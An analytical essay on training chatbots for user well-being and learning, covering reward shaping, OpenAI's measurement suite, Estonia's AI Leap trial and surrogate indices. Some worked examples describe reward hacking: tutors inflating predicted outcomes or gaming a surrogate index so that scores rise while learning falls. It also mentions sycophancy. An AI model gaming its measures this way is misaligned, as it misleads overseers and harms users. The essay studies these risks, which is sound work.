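The chatbot can act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with the user, or a coach that challenges the user. The user can always overrule the chatbot or switch roles. These choices can conflict. For example, a user named Sam could pick the coach and ask it to help him win an argument with his wife, Priya. The mode is supposed to limit harm to Priya, but the chatbot has only Sam's account.

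Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, which differ greatly in cost. The cheapest is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting them to see another person's side, or offering support without endorsing their view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict good outcomes. Even then, training could raise the score without improving outcomes, as happened with the teaching-quality score that rose while educators' ratings fell.

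A value model uses part of a conversation to predict how things will eventually turn out for the user. This signal takes more resources to develop because the developer needs real outcomes for many past conversations, but applying the model to new conversations takes few resources.

The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by what happened afterwards and rewarding the one that led to less regret or greater clarity. Developers don't have to work out which reply caused the outcome, but outcomes arrive late and depend heavily on luck. Suppose people ask a chatbot about a love interest's ambiguous behavior, and 40% of those who get reassurance later regret how they handled things, compared with 30% of those who get a franker answer. If a developer pairs the two kinds of conversation at random, the frank one turns out better in 28 of 100 pairs, the reassuring one in 18,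 and the other 54 are ties. About four in ten of the comparisons that aren't ties therefore reward the reassuring answer, even though it leads to regret more often.

With thousands of pairs, the frank answer would still score higher if the answers were assigned at random. But if the chatbot mostly reassures people whose love interest really is busy, reassurance will look better than it is.

The proposal also sets firm limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, so other benefits can't offset them. This could avoid the problem with the medical checklist, where easy points made up for serious omissions. The chatbot would watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for the same reassurance or signs of lost sleep. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role.

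### Spreading a late reward over earlier steps

A value model can also help with the credit-assignment problem. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add predictions to a reward without changing which behavior earns the most in the long run. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Here the potential is the predicted outcome. When the conversation moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, the training process adds

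γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. If γ is 1, the added reward is just the change in the prediction.

Suppose a learner starts with a 0.40 chance of passing an unaided exam, and a pass is worth 1. She has three sessions with a tutor and then passes. The potential after the exam is always 0, because nothing remains to predict.

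| | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward | Exam reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Session 2 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Session 3 | 0.70 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Exam | 0 | −0.70 | +1 | +0.30 |

The rewards add up to 0.60, which is the exam reward minus the 0.40 she started with. If she had failed, they would have added up to −0.40. The tutor can't influence the starting value, so the total still depends only on the exam. But the tutor now gets feedback after every session, including a sign that the second one went badly. If the tutor inflates the value model's estimate in a session, it loses the extra reward at the exam.

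Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps assign credit but can't specify the right goal. If the final reward were a return visit rather than a pass, shaping would only help the tutor learn faster how to bring people back.

The protection also disappears if the developer never collects the exam result, because the total is then the last prediction minus the first, or 0.30 for this learner. A tutor that pushes the prediction to 0.90 by getting her to sound confident earns 0.50, regardless of what she can do. Since most users will never report an outcome, developers will be tempted to train on the prediction alone.

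The discount factor can also make a distant outcome count for almost nothing. If γ is 0.99 per reply, an exam 1,200 replies after the first counts for only about six millionths of its full value when the first reply is scored.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) introduced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. The company developed it with the University of Tartu in Estonia and the SCALE Initiative at Stanford. Besides measuring how AI affects learners, it should provide "a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes." The suite includes instructions that adapt the chatbot to a particular style of teaching, and several ways to measure the results:

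- Classifiers find "learning moments" in de-identified chats and label features such as engagement and error correction.
- Graders score each moment on whether the learner reached their objective and whether the chatbot taught well.
- Other graders compare the same learner's chats over time, looking for changes in persistence, engagement and study strategies.
- Standardized tests from outside developers measure critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after a period of access.
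- Schools can contribute exam scores, classroom observations and attendance records.

Only the tests and exams can show what students can do alone, so ChatGPT, which delivers the standardized tests, must not help students answer them. The classifiers and most of the graders are given only the chats. A student who has learned to work independently may chat less, which a grader could mistake for lower engagement. A chatbot rewarded for persistence could also make problems needlessly long.

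OpenAI has not specified which scores it would train on. The chat-based scores are the obvious choice because they are plentiful, and the exams could then serve as held-out measures. The company expects each school system to decide how to balance different outcomes.

The suite grew out of a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting with instructions to guide students instead of just answering. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of study mode, while the control group used sources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews turned off. The sessions were meant to last 40 minutes. The main analysis was by intention to treat.

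In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The 15% is relative, so it would be 9 points if the control group averaged 60 and 6 points if it averaged 40. If study mode made no difference, two exams would still give a nearly 10% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the usual 5% threshold for each.

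A bigger weakness is that no group used ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI takes the early results as support for study mode's way of teaching, but the gain could come from having any chatbot. In the Middlebury trial, students learned more with ordinary ChatGPT than without it.

The trial also didn't show whether the gains lasted, which OpenAI gives as a reason for building the suite. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on Durham University's AI advice site, argues that when a company has to invent a new measure to show that its product works, this invites questions about the measure and the company's intentions.

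This suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI had just gotten a mixed result from conventional exams. But measuring persistence and memory over months could also reveal harm that a single exam misses. The conflict of interest is greatest with the graders, because OpenAI can keep adjusting them until its product looks good. It has much less control over a national exam that other people write and mark.

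The choice of measure can easily make a chatbot look better than it is. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 participants, run by researchers at Bocconi University in collaboration with the company, in which access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of students' work. But better work written with ChatGPT doesn't show that the students learned anything.

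### The Estonian study

OpenAI and its partners are testing the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The study is part of AI Leap, a national program that covers all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written with AI assistance, describes the program. The program's app uses ChatGPT's technology but asks questions before it helps. If a student wants an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The program tests the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists and adjusts it when it falls short.

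A randomized trial by the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI combines chat logs with standardized tests and measures of motivation, persistence and study strategies. Apolitical expected findings later in 2026. Researchers from Tartu presented the study at an OpenAI meeting around the start of the school year. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* mentions no results from the trial and calls the wider evidence "early and mixed." No findings on learning seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

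Low use could make any effect hard to find. By March 2026, about two months after the app became available, 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them, or fewer than one in five of all the students, used it each week. If the app raised weekly users' scores by 0.2 SD and did nothing for the rest, the average effect would be just under 0.04 SD. Even a trial with 10,000 students per group could barely detect that without adjusting for earlier scores. OpenAI and Apolitical also haven't explained what the control group receives, which matters because the program gave every school access from the start.

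A clear benefit would be evidence for the app and perhaps for the suite's measurements, but it wouldn't show what happens when a model is trained on those measurements. Under the program, no one may use students' conversations to train the underlying model.

The foundation behind the program also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which worked on it from January to June 2026. AI Leap lists the assessment's 12 risks, which include less reliable exams and homework, weaker relationships between teachers and students, data breaches, and "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by an outside company will convey values that conflict with Estonia's. The centre concludes that AI can strengthen education only if educational goals guide the technology.

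These harms are possible but have not been measured. The assessment team recommended regular checks on the program's effects on learning, teachers' work, equality, and Estonian language and culture, according to *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), a press release in Estonia's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht. The team included experts from outside the University of Tartu. But the program paid for the assessment, and the university helped build the app, so the assessment is more independent of OpenAI than of the program.

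### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A developer who can't wait months for an exam could try to predict the result from surrogates, early measurements that stand in for the later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang show how to combine several of them. The developer takes past records that include both the surrogates and the late outcome, and fits a formula that predicts one from the other. The formula's prediction for each person is the surrogate index. In a new randomized trial, the estimate is

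late effect = average index with the new chatbot − average index without it

The economists tested this on a job-training program in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the program's effect on employment over nine years.

The key assumption is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. Two groups of people with the same early measurements must therefore have the same expected outcome, whichever chatbot they used. The relationship between early measurements and late outcomes in the old records must also hold for the new users.

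Suppose past records for a tutor give this formula:

exam score in June = 20 + 0.5 × (test score after two weeks) + 2 × (days of practice in those weeks)

The developer then trains a new tutor to raise the index. The new tutor drills students on the kinds of questions that appear on the two-week test and sends reminders that get them to log in for a minute a day.

| | Test score | Days of practice | Predicted exam score | Actual exam score |
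|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tutor | 60 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| New tutor | 70 | 8 | 71 | 57 |

The index predicts a gain of 11 points, but students lose 3. In the old records, a day of practice usually meant half an hour of work, and a good test score reflected broader skill. With the new tutor neither is true, so students with a test score of 70 and eight days of practice do much worse in June than students with the same figures did in the old records.

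Nobody had trained the California program to raise the index, so its success doesn't show that the index would still predict outcomes after such training. The developer could measure practice in minutes instead of days, but the tutor might then find a different shortcut. A safer approach is to follow a random sample of each new version's users until June and compare the prediction with their actual results. This takes thousands of people if the effects are as small as those in the well-being trials.

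*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* proposes a way to use scarce long-term outcomes more efficiently. A developer trains several versions of a system on plentiful short-term feedback, giving each version different priorities. One version might weight clicks at 80% and likes at 20%, while another weights them at 40% and 60%. The developer then uses the long-term outcomes only to choose among these versions. This takes far less data than training a whole model on those outcomes, and it leaves fewer chances to exploit the long-term measure. But if every version learned only to please users, even the best may do little for growth.

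### Long experiments on online platforms

Online platforms have years of experience measuring long-term outcomes. Some run holdout experiments, in which a small random group goes without a change for months while everyone else gets it. Others keep random groups on different settings for just as long.

Pandora, a music service, varied the number of ads for almost 35 million people over 21 months. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) found that listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found that people who saw poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads. They built a model to predict this long-term effect from short-term measures, and Google halved the number of ads in mobile search. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first but increased them after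 about a year.

A short experiment can therefore get the size of an effect wrong, and sometimes its direction. But these companies were still measuring listening, clicks or visits. Denton and colleagues note that recommender systems, which choose what users see, moved from optimizing for short-term clicks to optimizing for "long-term value", but mostly defined that value as retention or continued engagement. These measures can miss problems such as addiction, and optimizing for them can make those problems worse.

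The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends relying on preferences that users state deliberately, through settings or surveys. Few people change their settings or answer surveys, so a platform can use the answers it has to predict what other users would say. Outside researchers can survey users about regret to check whether the platform is serving them. Asking users is better than inferring value from engagement, though a chatbot can still influence what users say they prefer and what they regret.

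### Measurement and privacy

In education, at least, later outcomes can clearly be measured, although critics of the well-being mode can argue that such outcomes are too noisy, incomplete and private to train on. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning with assessments that students could not complete with AI, mostly supervised exams on paper. AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Even with 19 universities, the estimate is too imprecise to rank two similar tutors.

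No equivalent exam exists for a marriage or a career decision, so a developer would have to contact users later. Anderson and colleagues want these follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already optimize for engagement, which can also affect people's lives and gets little scrutiny. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make a new store of personal data safe.

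The privacy risk depends on how the developer uses the outcomes. Comparing two finished chatbots requires only each person's score and which version they used, while training a value model requires linking each outcome to the conversation. A leak could then reveal both what someone confided about their marriage and whether the marriage ended. This is another reason to begin by using late outcomes to choose between models.

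### Paternalism and commercial pressure

Training for well-being also requires someone to decide what is good for users. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose a role, see the reasons for any pushback and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being differ between cultures.

Letting users overrule the chatbot doesn't fully solve the problem, because people want different things at different times. Someone trying to quit gambling might choose a coach in the morning and ask the concierge for betting tips at midnight. If switching takes one tap, users can drop the coach when they most need it, but a chatbot that refuses to switch overrides an adult's decision. Users could decide in advance how long a switch should take, though the developer would still choose the default.

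Few people may choose a demanding mode. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* quotes a similar worry from Estonia's program, that students would have little reason to use a model that asks annoying questions when another one on their phone answers everything. A developer could measure the benefit for people who volunteer for the mode by offering it to a random half of them.

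The company may not want the mode to succeed either. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction, even when a user would be better off with less. They want companies to disclose what each mode optimizes for and to repeat the same tests after every major update. These measures would make it easier to spot a mode that has drifted toward engagement, but the company would still earn more from people who keep coming back.

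A customer who pays for learning can change that incentive. The goal of Estonia's program isn't to increase use for its own sake. Its pilot-year budget is €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. But the risk assessment warns that a supplier could raise its prices, and a buyer who depends on one company has limited bargaining power.

### Changing the product instead of the training

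Some people think developers should leave the model's training unchanged and improve the product around it with better instructions, clear roles and warnings. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such additions, though they present this as an argument rather than an experimental finding.

The field trials support the product view more than this reply suggests, because neither GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base in Turkey nor the exam gain in Taipei required retraining the chatbot.

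OpenAI's response to the sycophantic GPT-4o is evidence against relying on instructions alone, because the company also went back to the previous version. Instructions are still the sensible place to start, because a developer can change them in hours and test them without building a new reward. Retraining makes more sense for behavior that persists despite good instructions or returns whenever a user pushes back.
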